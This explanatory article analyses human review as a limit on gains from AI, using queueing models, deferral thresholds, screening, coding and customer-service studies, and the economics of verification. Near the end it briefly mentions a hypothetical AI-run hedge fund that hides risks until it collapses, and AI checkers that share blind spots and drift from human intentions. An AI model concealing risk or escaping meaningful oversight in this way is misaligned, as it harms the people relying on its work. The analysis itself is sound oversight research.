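The arrival rate (λ) is the number of tasks that arrive per hour. Utilisation (ρ) is the share of time the reviewer is busy, which equals λ times the mean human time per task in hours (m). If ρ reaches 100%, the queue grows without limit. Variability (c²) is the variance of the human time per task divided by the square of its mean, so it is zero if every task takes equally long.

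Bartolucci and Vivo use the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a result from the 1930s. If tasks arrive at random and one reviewer takes them in order, the average wait before the reviewer starts on a task is

**W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m**

The first factor measures congestion and rises steeply as the reviewer runs out of spare time. It is 1 at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. The second factor accounts for long jobs, which hold up every task behind them.

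Suppose one reviewer receives 0.8 tasks an hour. A task done by hand takes 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. With AI, the reviewer spends 20 minutes checking each draft, but one time in ten an error gets through and adds 300 minutes of rework.

| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean human time per task | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Utilisation | 80% | 67% |
| Congestion factor, ρ/(1 − ρ) | 4 | 2 |
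| Variability, c² | 0.25 | 3.24 |
| Variability factor, (1 + c²)/2 | 0.625 | 2.12 |
| Average wait | 150 minutes | 212 minutes |
| Average wait plus human time | 210 minutes | 262 minutes |

A manager who tracked only the time spent per task would see a 17% improvement and miss that the average task took 52 minutes longer to finish. AI halves the congestion factor but more than triples the variability factor. Tasks with rework are a tenth of the total but take 64% of the reviewer's working time, so a new task that finds the reviewer busy usually has to wait for one of them. If half of the tasks needed 60 minutes of rework instead, the mean time spent per task would still be 50 minutes, but the average wait would fall to 68 minutes.

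### When AI shortens the queue

Comparing the formula for the two ways of working gives Bartolucci and Vivo's condition. AI shortens the average wait if

**(1 + c²_AI) / (1 + c²_hand) < (m_hand / m_AI)² × (1 − ρ_AI) / (1 − ρ_hand)**

The left side is the increase in variability, and the right side is the largest increase that the time saved can offset. In the example, the left side is 3.4 and the right side is 2.4, so AI lengthens the wait. The right side grows as the manual system approaches its limit, because freeing reviewers' time helps most when they have almost none to spare.

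| Tasks per hour | Average wait by hand | Average wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 minutes | 76 minutes |
| 0.8 | 150 minutes | 212 minutes |
| 0.95 | 11.9 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 1.1 | grows without limit | 19.4 hours |

The two are equal at about 0.89 tasks an hour. At 0.8 an hour, using AI for only some of the tasks doesn't help, since sending it half gives an average wait of 189 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo prove that if all tasks are alike, the shortest wait always comes from using AI for as many or as few tasks as possible. If tasks differ, a firm can do better by giving the AI the kinds that rarely need rework.

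In the last row, AI rescues a team that can't keep up by hand. This requires the review time plus the expected rework to be less than the time to do the task by hand. Here that is 20 + 0.1 × 300 = 50 minutes, which is less than 60. If more than 13% of tasks needed rework, AI would add to the overload, however quickly it wrote its drafts. The team must also use AI for enough of its work. With the times in hours, the minimum share is

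**(λ × m_hand − 1) / [λ × (m_hand − m_AI)]**

At 1.1 tasks an hour, this is 55%. At 1.2 or more, even using AI for every task wouldn't be enough.

### Assumptions that matter

The model treats the review and rework of a task as one uninterrupted job. In practice, an error is usually found later, and the reviewer can choose when to fix it. If rework in the example came back as separate jobs at scattered times, the average wait would be about 188 minutes. If the reviewer also took new drafts before any waiting rework, new drafts would wait about 85 minutes, much less than the 150 minutes when the work is done by hand, and rework jobs would wait about 256. So a firm may be able to avoid the longer queue by changing the order of work, if the rework isn't urgent. Long jobs would also cause less delay if several reviewers shared a queue, because a long job occupies only one of them.

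Real work often arrives in clusters, for example before a deadline. Bartolucci and Vivo expect this to make the problem with AI worse, but their own approximation for such cases suggests the opposite. It replaces the 1 in the variability factor with the variability of the gaps between arrivals. If that variability is 3, the average wait in the example is 390 minutes by hand and 312 with AI. Clusters lengthen waits most when reviewers have little spare time, and they have more with AI.

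### Why busy reviewers check less

Tired reviewers miss more errors, but Bartolucci and Vivo show that even a reviewer who never tires should spend less time on each draft when the queue is long, because every minute spent on one draft delays the others.

In their model, the reviewer sees warning signs in a draft and estimates the probability p that it contains an error. After r hours of review, a share e^(−κr) of errors remains, where κ measures how quickly the reviewer finds them. An escaped error costs L. An hour of review costs θ, which includes the delay to other tasks. The reviewer minimises θr + pLe^(−κr), and should therefore review a draft only if

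**p > θ / (κL)**

The reviewer stops checking when the remaining risk of an error equals the threshold θ, because further work would cost more than the losses it prevents. A longer queue raises θ, so more drafts go out unread and more errors remain in the drafts the reviewer does check.

The effect is strongest when busy periods also bring harder cases. In one of the paper's numerical examples, risky drafts become more common, which lengthens the queue and raises the threshold from 11% to 33%. By the paper's formula, the review time for a draft with a 50% chance of error then falls from 46 minutes to 13. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), another theoretical model, finds that tight time limits can lead workers who are poor at checking to use AI output unchecked, even if they would otherwise avoid AI.

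But Bartolucci and Vivo hold L fixed. If the same reviewers have to do the rework, an escaped error does more harm when they are busy, which is a reason to check more carefully. A team that skips checks to clear its queue may make the queue longer. In the worked case, lengthening every review from 20 minutes to 21 raises the average wait from 212 minutes to 223 if the extra minute catches nothing, but lowers it to 209 if the extra minute cuts the share of tasks that need rework from 10% to 9.7%.

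### What data would test the theory

*Queue & AI* is a theoretical paper, and its numbers are illustrations. To test it, a firm would need to record when each task arrives, when someone starts on it and how much human time it takes, including any later rework. The firm would also need to link rework to the original task, even if another team does it. If customers or auditors deal with the errors instead, AI will appear to save more time than it does.

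The firm would also need a lot of data, because the wait depends heavily on rare cases. If the true rework rate is 10%, a sample of 100 tasks could easily show 7% or 13%. The formula gives an average wait of 111 minutes at 7% and 427 minutes at 13%.

Some companies already keep much of this information. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 customer service chats from an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The records include the time of each message and whether the customer came back about the same issue within seven days, which happened after 43% of chats. AI shortened the average chat and had little effect on how often customers came back. To apply the queueing formula, researchers would also need to know how much worker time the return visits took, since a few very long visits could take more time than many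 short ones.

### Escalating less when the queue is long

The earlier rule was to escalate an output if the expected loss that a review prevents (p × g × L) exceeds the cost of the review (R). When tasks are waiting, the cost of delaying them should be added to R. If each $86 review also delays other work at a cost of $86, the threshold in the earlier example doubles from 6.1% to 12.3%.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how this threshold should change with the length of the queue. In their model, an AI answers a stream of questions and gives a confidence level for each answer. The system either releases the answer or sends the question to experts, who are always right but may be busy. The best rule compares the expected loss from a wrong answer with the cost of the review plus a penalty for the extra waiting it causes, now and later. The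 researchers prove that this total never falls as the queue grows, so the system should escalate less readily when the queue is longer.

In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts finish a question in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight questions. The table shows the resulting thresholds for the last round, when no more questions will arrive. Thresholds in earlier rounds are at least as high, because an escalation can also delay future questions.

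| Questions already waiting | Escalate if the chance of an error exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 7 | 91% |
| 8 (queue full) | never |

Slow experts therefore lead to more wrong answers, even under the best rule. In one set of simulations, the AI alone was right 68% of the time. When the experts could finish a question in every round, the whole system was right 99.4% of the time. This fell to 90.7% when they finished a question in 60% of rounds, and to 77.1% when they did so in 20%.

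On medical exam questions, with experts who finished one question every five rounds, rules that ignored the queue left it full about half the time. Their extra cost over the best possible rule was more than 200 times that of the researchers' better queue-aware method.

When the queue is full, this model releases the AI's answer, however doubtful it is. That may be reasonable for a routine customer question, but a hospital or a bank could hold the answer back and accept the delay. A firm should decide in advance which outputs may go out unreviewed when its reviewers are overloaded, so that this doesn't depend only on the length of the queue.

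Escalating fewer answers also provides less information about the AI's accuracy, because only expert review shows whether an answer was right. One method in the experiments relied on the average results so far. If a type of answer did well at first by luck, the method stopped escalating it, so no later review could correct the mistake. On the medical questions, its extra cost was about 22 times that of a method that assumed the worst until it had enough reviews. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the same problem on social media platforms, where a backlog of posts awaiting human review delays the feedback that the software learns from. A firm should therefore keep some random audits even when its reviewers are busy.

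### More output for the same reviewers

The queueing examples hold the arrival rate fixed, but AI also makes it easier to produce things that need review. In the worked case, AI cuts the human time per task from 60 minutes to 50. If the number of tasks then rises by 20%, the reviewer is as busy as before AI, but the average wait rises from the original 150 minutes to 424. Even if no draft needed rework and each review took only 20 minutes, four times as many tasks would overload the reviewer.

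Some organisations have seen growth on this scale. Engineering Archive's *AI Slop* (2025) reports that monthly submissions to its server for unreviewed engineering papers rose from about 60 to nearly 200. To keep their total workload steady, its moderators would have had to spend about 70% less time on each paper. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a jump in applications to the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November total. The trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting.

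Journal submissions are growing unevenly, and AI may not explain all of the growth. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) compares submissions in the first quarter of 2026 with 2025. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Legitimate growth could produce the same pattern, according to the article.

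The time needed to review each item can also rise. Moderators at arXiv, the largest server for unreviewed papers in physics, mathematics and computing, used to rely partly on good writing as a sign of good work. Data & Society, a research institute, quotes a moderator as saying that polished but meaningless papers are often impossible to spot without more careful reading.

Customers may also ask for more help when help is easier to get. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) uses a theoretical model in which demand depends on the quality of service, and finds that adding a chatbot doesn't necessarily reduce the number of staff a company needs. The company may do better to keep its staff and have them give more thorough help.

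### What a cap on admissions guarantees

A firm can pause its own AI when the review queue gets too long, but a journal or patent office can't control how much others submit. Naito measures reviewers' load as the number of submissions multiplied by the review time for each. If this load grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' hours delays overload by only 2.6 years. Lowering the growth rate, for example by capping what enters review, helps much more.

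Naito proposes capping reviewers' total hours, for example at 100 a week, and carrying unfinished work over to the next week. This ensures that reviewers never have to rush to clear the queue, but waits can still grow long. If submissions need 110 hours of review a week, the backlog grows by 10 hours each week, and after a year a new submission waits more than five weeks. To limit the backlog, the review office must also limit how much work it admits. If demand started at 50 hours a week and grew by 30% a year, after ten years the office could review only about 15% of it. The office would have to use fees, quotas or lotteries to decide which submissions to admit.

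Limiting the number of submissions is simpler, but people may respond by putting more into each one. Patent applicants can add claims and pages, which AI makes easy, so the total load can keep growing even if the number of applications doesn't. Naito therefore suggests also making long and complex submissions more costly to file. In simulations, the combined limits postponed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding reviewers. But this result depends on guesses about how applicants would behave, and most of the benefit disappeared if they learned to get around the complexity rule within about six years.

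Machine-learning conferences also face the opposite tactic. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain that some authors submit many papers with small variations on the same theme, a problem they say generative AI makes worse. Limiting the number of papers per author suits this problem better. For 2027, ICLR, another large conference, allows each author at most 20 papers, and at most one on which no author is qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of the papers submitted in 2026 had no qualified author. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by its own reviewers.

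The limit of 20 will probably reduce the total only slightly, because fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. The limit of one could reduce it more, since about 40% of the papers without a qualified reviewer came from authors who had submitted several. But the organisers admit that it will also hold back some good work by junior researchers and give newcomers a reason to add a qualified reviewer as an author in name only.

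## Results from clinics and workplaces

A breast-screening programme has to read the mammogram of every woman who attends, so it can't limit what enters review the way a conference can. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and these specialists are in short supply, according to Lund University. A large Swedish trial, MASAI, tested whether software could identify which mammograms need the second radiologist.

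### Breast screening with one reader or two

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the mammograms with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

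About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That makes an average of 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2, a cut of 45%. The reported reduction in reading workload is almost the same, at 44%, so it seems to be based on the number of readings rather than the time they took. A radiologist who reads alone may take longer over each mammogram. The reduction in readings can't exceed 50% as long as a human reads every mammogram.

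The main test of quality was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. Readers missed some of these on the mammogram, while others grew later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The first row of the table comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

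| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial ruled out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, as it was designed to do. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so a small increase is still possible, and the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

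The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. If all of them would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers would have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000 women, but they fell by only 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel sees a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The published results don't include data on deaths, which would help to settle the question.

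In MASAI, screening with AI found more cancers without raising the false-positive rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, doctors called back 2.2% for further tests with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The trial introduced the risk score and the marks on the images together, so we can't tell which of them helped. A clinic that used only the score to remove second readings might save the same work without finding more cancers.

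The saving also depends on where a clinic sets the threshold for a second reading, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which lists reductions in workload from 38% in one British region to 63% in a Danish simulation. A programme with double reading can cut its readings by 63% only if some mammograms have no human reader, which is a much riskier design than MASAI's.

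### Coding when output grows faster than review

In the best-known trial of AI coding, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks from their own projects in 2025, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR timed the developers but not the colleagues who reviewed their code.

That result describes the tools of early 2025. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment, the raw estimates were speed-ups of 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones. METR considers them weak evidence. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers avoided tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to time each task. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but can't say by how much.

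*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 code changes by 802 developers across a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of changes each engineer merged. By the end of the study period, AI was writing about 90% of the changes, and the average active developer submitted 44 a month, up from 21.

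Some of that growth may not have come from AI. Developers chose when to start using it, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after, relative to colleagues in the same months. On this stricter measure, AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The gain was 44% in newer code repositories but only 12% in those from before 2022, where it was not statistically significant. This may be one reason METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, had such a different result.

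The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The table applies the researchers' percentages to 100 changes submitted in early 2025.

| Review by people | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

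Reviewers as a group commented on about 1.7 times as many changes, only slightly more than the growth in their number. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. Reviewers apparently could not carefully review any more than that, and the company handled the rest with quick approvals and AI reviewers. The share of changes with an AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

Review also delayed the AI's work. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than other changes to get from the first human review to merging, after adjusting for author, month and size. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision, so the delay doesn't seem to come from extra rework. The true delay may be larger, because late in the study the company let some changes skip human review.

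The drop in human review had no visible effect on quality. The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all changes grew 1.8-fold, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. They also had no data on outages, defects that customers found, or how hard the code had become to maintain. Maintainers reject about half of the AI code that passes tests, often for problems that would never force a company to undo a change.

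Other research is mixed on whether AI makes code harder to maintain. In an earlier study by He and colleagues, open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor gained speed at first but ended up with more complex code. In a controlled experiment they cite, developers found code written with AI no harder to extend.

AI reviewers might help people keep up with reviews. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes an AI review assistant that its developers tested in an experiment with more than 200 engineers. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports that review time in that experiment fell by 23% per change and 40% per line of code. The shorter times don't show whether the engineers caught as many faults, since people who trust an assistant may read less.

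*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. AI review could still have helped if the most overloaded teams were the first to adopt it. Developers found it more useful when the company set aside time for review, when authors did more checking before submitting a change, and when reviewers concentrated on design and intent.

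### Customer service and the cost of a late handover

The Alibaba experiment by Wang and colleagues covers both the AI's work and what happens after a worker takes over. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to do their jobs with or without an AI agent. The agent handled standard requests, which made up about 6% of chats, while a worker supervised and could take over. Software also monitored the chats and passed those that seemed to be going wrong to the worker.

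Workers took 65% of the chats over from the AI. The researchers matched each AI chat with a similar one that a person had handled from the start. The table converts their logarithmic estimates of duration into percentages.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Duration | Rating out of 5 | Customers who came back within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower | no clear change |
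| Handover because the request was beyond the AI | 44% | 21% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
| Handover because the customer was frustrated | 9% | 50% longer | 0.93 lower | up 6 points |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | down 3 points, possibly by chance |

Chats that the AI handed over to a human were slower, but some would have been slow even if a human had handled them from the start. The researchers matched chats on the type of request and the customer's history, among other things, but couldn't know which of the human-only chats the AI would have failed to resolve. The matched chats may therefore have been easier than the ones the AI handed over and harder than the ones it finished alone.

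The timing of the handover seems to matter a lot. Software usually detected frustration late in the chat, after several failed exchanges with the AI. Workers who took over at that point wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other handovers. Wang and colleagues suggest that these workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier and had better results, though they may also have picked chats they thought they could save.

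A longer chat doesn't necessarily take more of a worker's time, since the AI handles the first part. After a handover, workers exchanged messages with the customer a little over five times on average. Including the chats the AI finished alone, the average for all the AI's chats is about 3.5, compared with 7.2 for all chats in the experiment. By this rough measure, the AI halved the workers' share of the conversation. But the 7.2 includes more complicated requests, and the 3.5 leaves out the time workers spent watching the AI.

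Across all chats, the average duration fell by about 3%. Most of that drop probably came from the 94% of chats that didn't involve the AI. Workers with an AI agent switched away from the customers in those chats less often, so the chats became about 2% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. The AI's own chats improved more, but there were too few of them to affect the average as much. The study didn't measure whether Alibaba needed fewer workers.

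Ratings fell sharply in the chats the AI finished alone, even though customers were no more likely to contact the firm again. A firm that tracked only repeat contacts would have missed the drop. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, may have had a similar problem. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of customer chats and had cut repeat inquiries by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company started recruiting human agents again. Klarna kept the assistant and gave no figures for the drop in quality.

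Escalation rates can mislead too. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports an online test of a new design for a customer assistant. Replies that offered to connect the customer to a person fell from 9.6% to 2.5% of all replies, and replies that did so at the customer's request fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. But the rate at which customers actually reached a person fell only from 8.6% to 8.2%, so counting the assistant's replies alone would have greatly overstated the reduction in staff work.

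### Translation when editors see only doubtful sentences

Translation companies have tried to avoid paying an editor to read everything. Quality estimation software predicts how good a machine translation is without comparing it to a human translation. A company can publish high-scoring sentences as they are and send the rest to an editor.

In *Validating Quality Estimation in a Computer-Aided Translation Workflow*, Alva-Manchego, Specia and colleagues (2021) measured how much this would save. Professional translators edited every sentence while the software recorded their time, and other translators judged whether the machine and edited versions were acceptable. The researchers then calculated the results for different thresholds. The table shows the results for consumer complaints that a public body needed to translate for internal use.

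| | Sentences edited | Editing time | Acceptable sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, edit everything | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Dutch, edit scores below 0.90 | 56% | 64% | 84% |
| Dutch, edit nothing | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| French, edit everything | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| French, edit scores below 0.90 | 81% | 73% | 91% |
| French, edit scores below 0.85 | 61% | 52% | 84% |
| French, edit nothing | 0% | 0% | 50% |

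The scores clearly helped for French. If editors had spent 52% of the full editing time on randomly chosen sentences, about 73% of the translations would have been acceptable, compared with 84% using the scores. For Dutch, random choice would have given 82% for the same editing time, close to the 84% with the scores. The sentences chosen using the Dutch scores tended to take longer to edit, which offset most of the benefit.

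Even with perfectly accurate scores, a filter that skipped only the sentences the editors left unchanged would have cut editing time by just 6% for Dutch and 1% for French, because the machine's drafts were so poor. On the public body's website texts, where the drafts were better, the same filter would have saved 21% for Dutch and 27% for French. Machine translation has improved since 2021, so a filter could now save more. But the thresholds were applied to old recordings, and editors might work differently if they saw only the difficult sentences.

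Some companies show quality estimation scores for machine translations to editors who still read everything. Liu, Dai and Li (2025), in *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow*, had 31 translation students edit machine-translated news texts with and without scores. The students took 0.95 seconds per word with scores, 25% less than the 1.27 seconds they took without. They all worked without scores first and with scores a week later, so practice may explain part of the gain. The study didn't compare the quality of the finished translations.

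In *Smarter edits?*, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) had eight professional Dutch translators edit texts with and without highlighted errors, and varied the order. Highlights improved neither speed nor overall quality, but they helped translators fix the serious mistakes, such as a missing negation, that the researchers had planted in each text. Translators fixed 62.5% of these without highlights and 90.6% with them.

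That comparison overstates the software's benefit, because the software found only 10 or 11 of the 16 planted mistakes and the researchers highlighted the rest by hand. If translators fixed unhighlighted mistakes as often as they fixed mistakes in plain texts, the software's highlights alone would have raised the share fixed to about 80%. The share could be lower if translators paid less attention to unhighlighted text. Five of the eight translators said the highlights had made no difference to the errors they found, so asking users isn't a reliable way to judge such a tool.

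The source of a draft translation can also help predict severe errors. Nunziatini and Speroni (2026), in *AI Post-Editing in Production*, studied a system at the translation company Welocalize in which AI corrects drafts from several sources. Drafts reused from old translations of similar but not identical sentences made up 19% of the text segments but had 33% of the severe errors, about twice the rate of the rest. The company could send these drafts to editors first without needing a quality score, though the study didn't measure how much human time this would take.

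Flagging is hard partly because translators disagree about what counts as an error. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found too little agreement, either among people or between people and AI models, to draw even tentative conclusions. In Alva-Manchego's study, raters accepted more of the raw French website translations than of the edited ones, probably because different people judged each set. There is even less evidence for rare languages. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) proposes sending risky passages of Pali, an ancient Buddhist language, to experts, but nobody has yet tested the complete workflow.

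### Why the results differ

Four factors account for much of the difference between these cases.

| | Cost of review compared with doing the task | Ability to flag doubtful cases | Cost of an escaped error | Speed of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | The same, since both are readings | Good enough to choose between one reader and two | Very high | Up to two years |
| Coding | Lower than writing by hand, but often higher than having AI write | Good for failed tests, poor for bad design | Low to very high | Minutes for tests, months or years for maintenance |
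| Customer service | A takeover needs most of a normal conversation | Good for requests beyond the AI, late for frustration | Usually low | Minutes for ratings, a week for repeat contact |
| Translation | Often most of the editing work when drafts are poor | Varies by language | Low for internal notes, high for medical texts | Often none unless a reader complains |

The programme in MASAI saved work because it already had everything read twice. Low-cost review doesn't explain the saving, since a second reading takes as much skill as the first. A firm that has one person check each output can make a similar saving only by leaving some outputs unread. The software company did this with about a third of its changes, but He and colleagues' data don't show whether those were the safest ones.

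A wrong flag in MASAI usually meant that one person read a woman's mammogram instead of two, whereas a wrong score in the translation study let a bad sentence through with no human check. The translation study's design suits only texts whose errors have minor consequences, such as translations for internal use.

Fast feedback lets a firm correct a bad threshold before it does much harm. Alibaba could compare ratings within days and hand over frustrated customers sooner. The software company had fast feedback on output but slow feedback on maintenance, so its target metric showed the gain long before any maintenance problems could appear. Breast screening has the slowest feedback and the rarest errors. MASAI followed more than 100,000 women and recorded only about 175 interval cancers across both groups, too few to show whether AI had reduced them. A single clinic could not learn this from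 its own patients, so clinics have to pool their results before they change who reads which scans.

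## Whether human checking limits the gains from AI

At the software company in the coding study, about a third of changes went into use without human review as AI output outgrew the reviewers. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the whole economy is heading the same way, and that human verification will replace intelligence as the main limit on growth. Their argument has four steps:

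1. The cost of automating tasks falls fast.
2. The cost of human verification falls slowly, if at all.
3. AI output has its full value only if someone has verified it.
4. Firms will therefore use unverified output and pass some of the risk to others.

### The verifiable share and the measurability gap

Catalini and colleagues give each task two costs. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is

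**cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience**

Feedback time is how long it takes to discover an error. It ranges from milliseconds for a program that won't compile to years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost of verification because an expert can foresee some errors. AI does a task if automating it costs less than paying a person, and people verify the result if verification costs less than the budget for it.

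The verifiable share is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably and people can verify affordably. The measurability gap is the share that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, AI can affordably do 60 and people can affordably verify 50, but only 30 are in both groups. The verifiable share is 30% and the gap is 10 percentage points, yet AI would do 30 tasks that nobody can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues recognise that the gap can mislead in this way and treat it as a rough gauge of pressure.

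### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a piece of work takes people 100 hours. AI takes over all of the doing, and review takes 25 hours. However fast the AI becomes, the same people can produce at most four times as much as before. This is the ceiling for a single task (3.7 in GDPval) applied to a whole economy, where AI may also be unable to do some of the work. If AI does a share z of the work, and reviewing it takes a fraction r of the time people used to spend on it, then

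**largest gain = 1 / [1 − z(1 − r)]**

| Share of work AI does | Review takes a quarter of the original time | Review takes a tenth | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 100% | 4 | 10 | no limit |

When AI does half of the work, removing review would raise the gain only from 1.6x to 2x, because people still have to do the other half. Review becomes the main limit only when AI can do nearly all of the work.

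Even a fourfold gain would equal 70 years of economic growth at 2% a year. Catalini and colleagues write that if AI did 99% of the execution, the remaining 1% of human oversight would still hold back growth. But if that 1% means 1% of the original human time, output could grow a hundredfold before oversight limited it.

The table assumes that everyone who used to do the work can review it. Suppose only 10 of 30 workers can, each worker does one task a day by hand, and a review takes a quarter of a day. The 10 reviewers can check 40 AI outputs a day while the other 20 workers continue by hand, so output doubles from 30 tasks a day to 60 instead of quadrupling. The number of qualified reviewers can therefore matter as much as the time each review takes.

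Catalini and colleagues say that verification capacity strictly caps the value of AI's work, but their core equations don't include this cap. The equations use the share of task types that people can afford to verify, not the hours needed to check each output. If that share stays at 30%, doubling AI labour doubles verified work without adding reviewers. Catalini and colleagues argue separately, in words, that reviewers couldn't keep up and that the share would fall towards zero.

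### Whether verification stays expensive

The first premise has the most data behind it. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray cites researchers' figures showing that AI's score on a benchmark of software issues rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. The tests behind such scores accept some wrong patches, but GDPval also shows rapid progress, and an attempt at a GDPval task costs less than a dollar. The time workers spend giving AI context may fall more slowly. In Glean's survey it was 2.3 hours a week, and more computing power doesn't shorten it by itself.

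Catalini and colleagues assume the shape of the verification curve instead of estimating it. Data from the software company provide some support, since the median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month after AI had greatly increased the amount of code. But the data cover only one company over little more than two years.

Better tools could raise the limit on gains from AI by cutting review time. The AI assistant DeputyDev reduced review time by 23% per change. One such cut would raise a fourfold limit to 5.2-fold, and a cut of that size every year would raise it above tenfold within four years. However, the experimental display for checking an agent's answers saved reviewers only about 5% of their time, and they accepted as many wrong answers as before.

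Catalini and colleagues agree that tools can help, and recommend investing in software that condenses an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can follow. They also accept that some results are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, which people can use safely without knowing how the AI found them. But their formula leaves out reading time. It gives the same verification cost for a report that takes ten minutes to read as for one that takes a day, if errors in both take equally long to appear. The formula suits long-term investments better than most office work, where a reviewer can often find an error long before it does any harm.

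Another objection is that AI can check AI. Catalini and colleagues call this a "tempting shortcut" because the two systems may share blind spots. In their model, AI drifts away from human intentions much faster when AI checks it than when humans do, but the size of the difference is an assumption. Shared blind spots make additional AI judges less useful, as in the panel of nine that was worth about two, but AI checks can still be better than human ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while people blocked about 14%.

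The premise is also partly true by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, for example as a software test, the paper counts it as execution instead of verification. The verification that remains is therefore hard to automate, and the open question is how much of it there will be.

### Whether unchecked output has value

In the paper's equations, AI work that nobody verifies adds nothing to production, even if it is correct. This is hard to reconcile with the many outputs that need no human check. In the earlier example, 5.6% of the outputs that passed an automated check were wrong, and each error cost $2,000. Using one of these outputs unread therefore cost $112 in errors on average and replaced $361 of expert work.

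Catalini and colleagues answer that unverified work can hide failures that appear much later. They describe an AI-run hedge fund that earns steady returns by taking on invisible risks, until a market shock destroys it. If the errors in the earlier example cost $10,000 each instead of $2,000, the average loss would be $560 per output, and the firm would have done better to pay the expert. The premise is therefore reasonable for work whose errors are severe and slow to appear, but not for AI output in general.

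Less review is also worthwhile as models become more reliable, because more of their work has an error rate below the level at which a review is worth its cost (6.1% in the earlier example). Catalini and colleagues derive the same result in a footnote, showing that a firm's best verification budget falls as AI becomes better aligned with what people intend.

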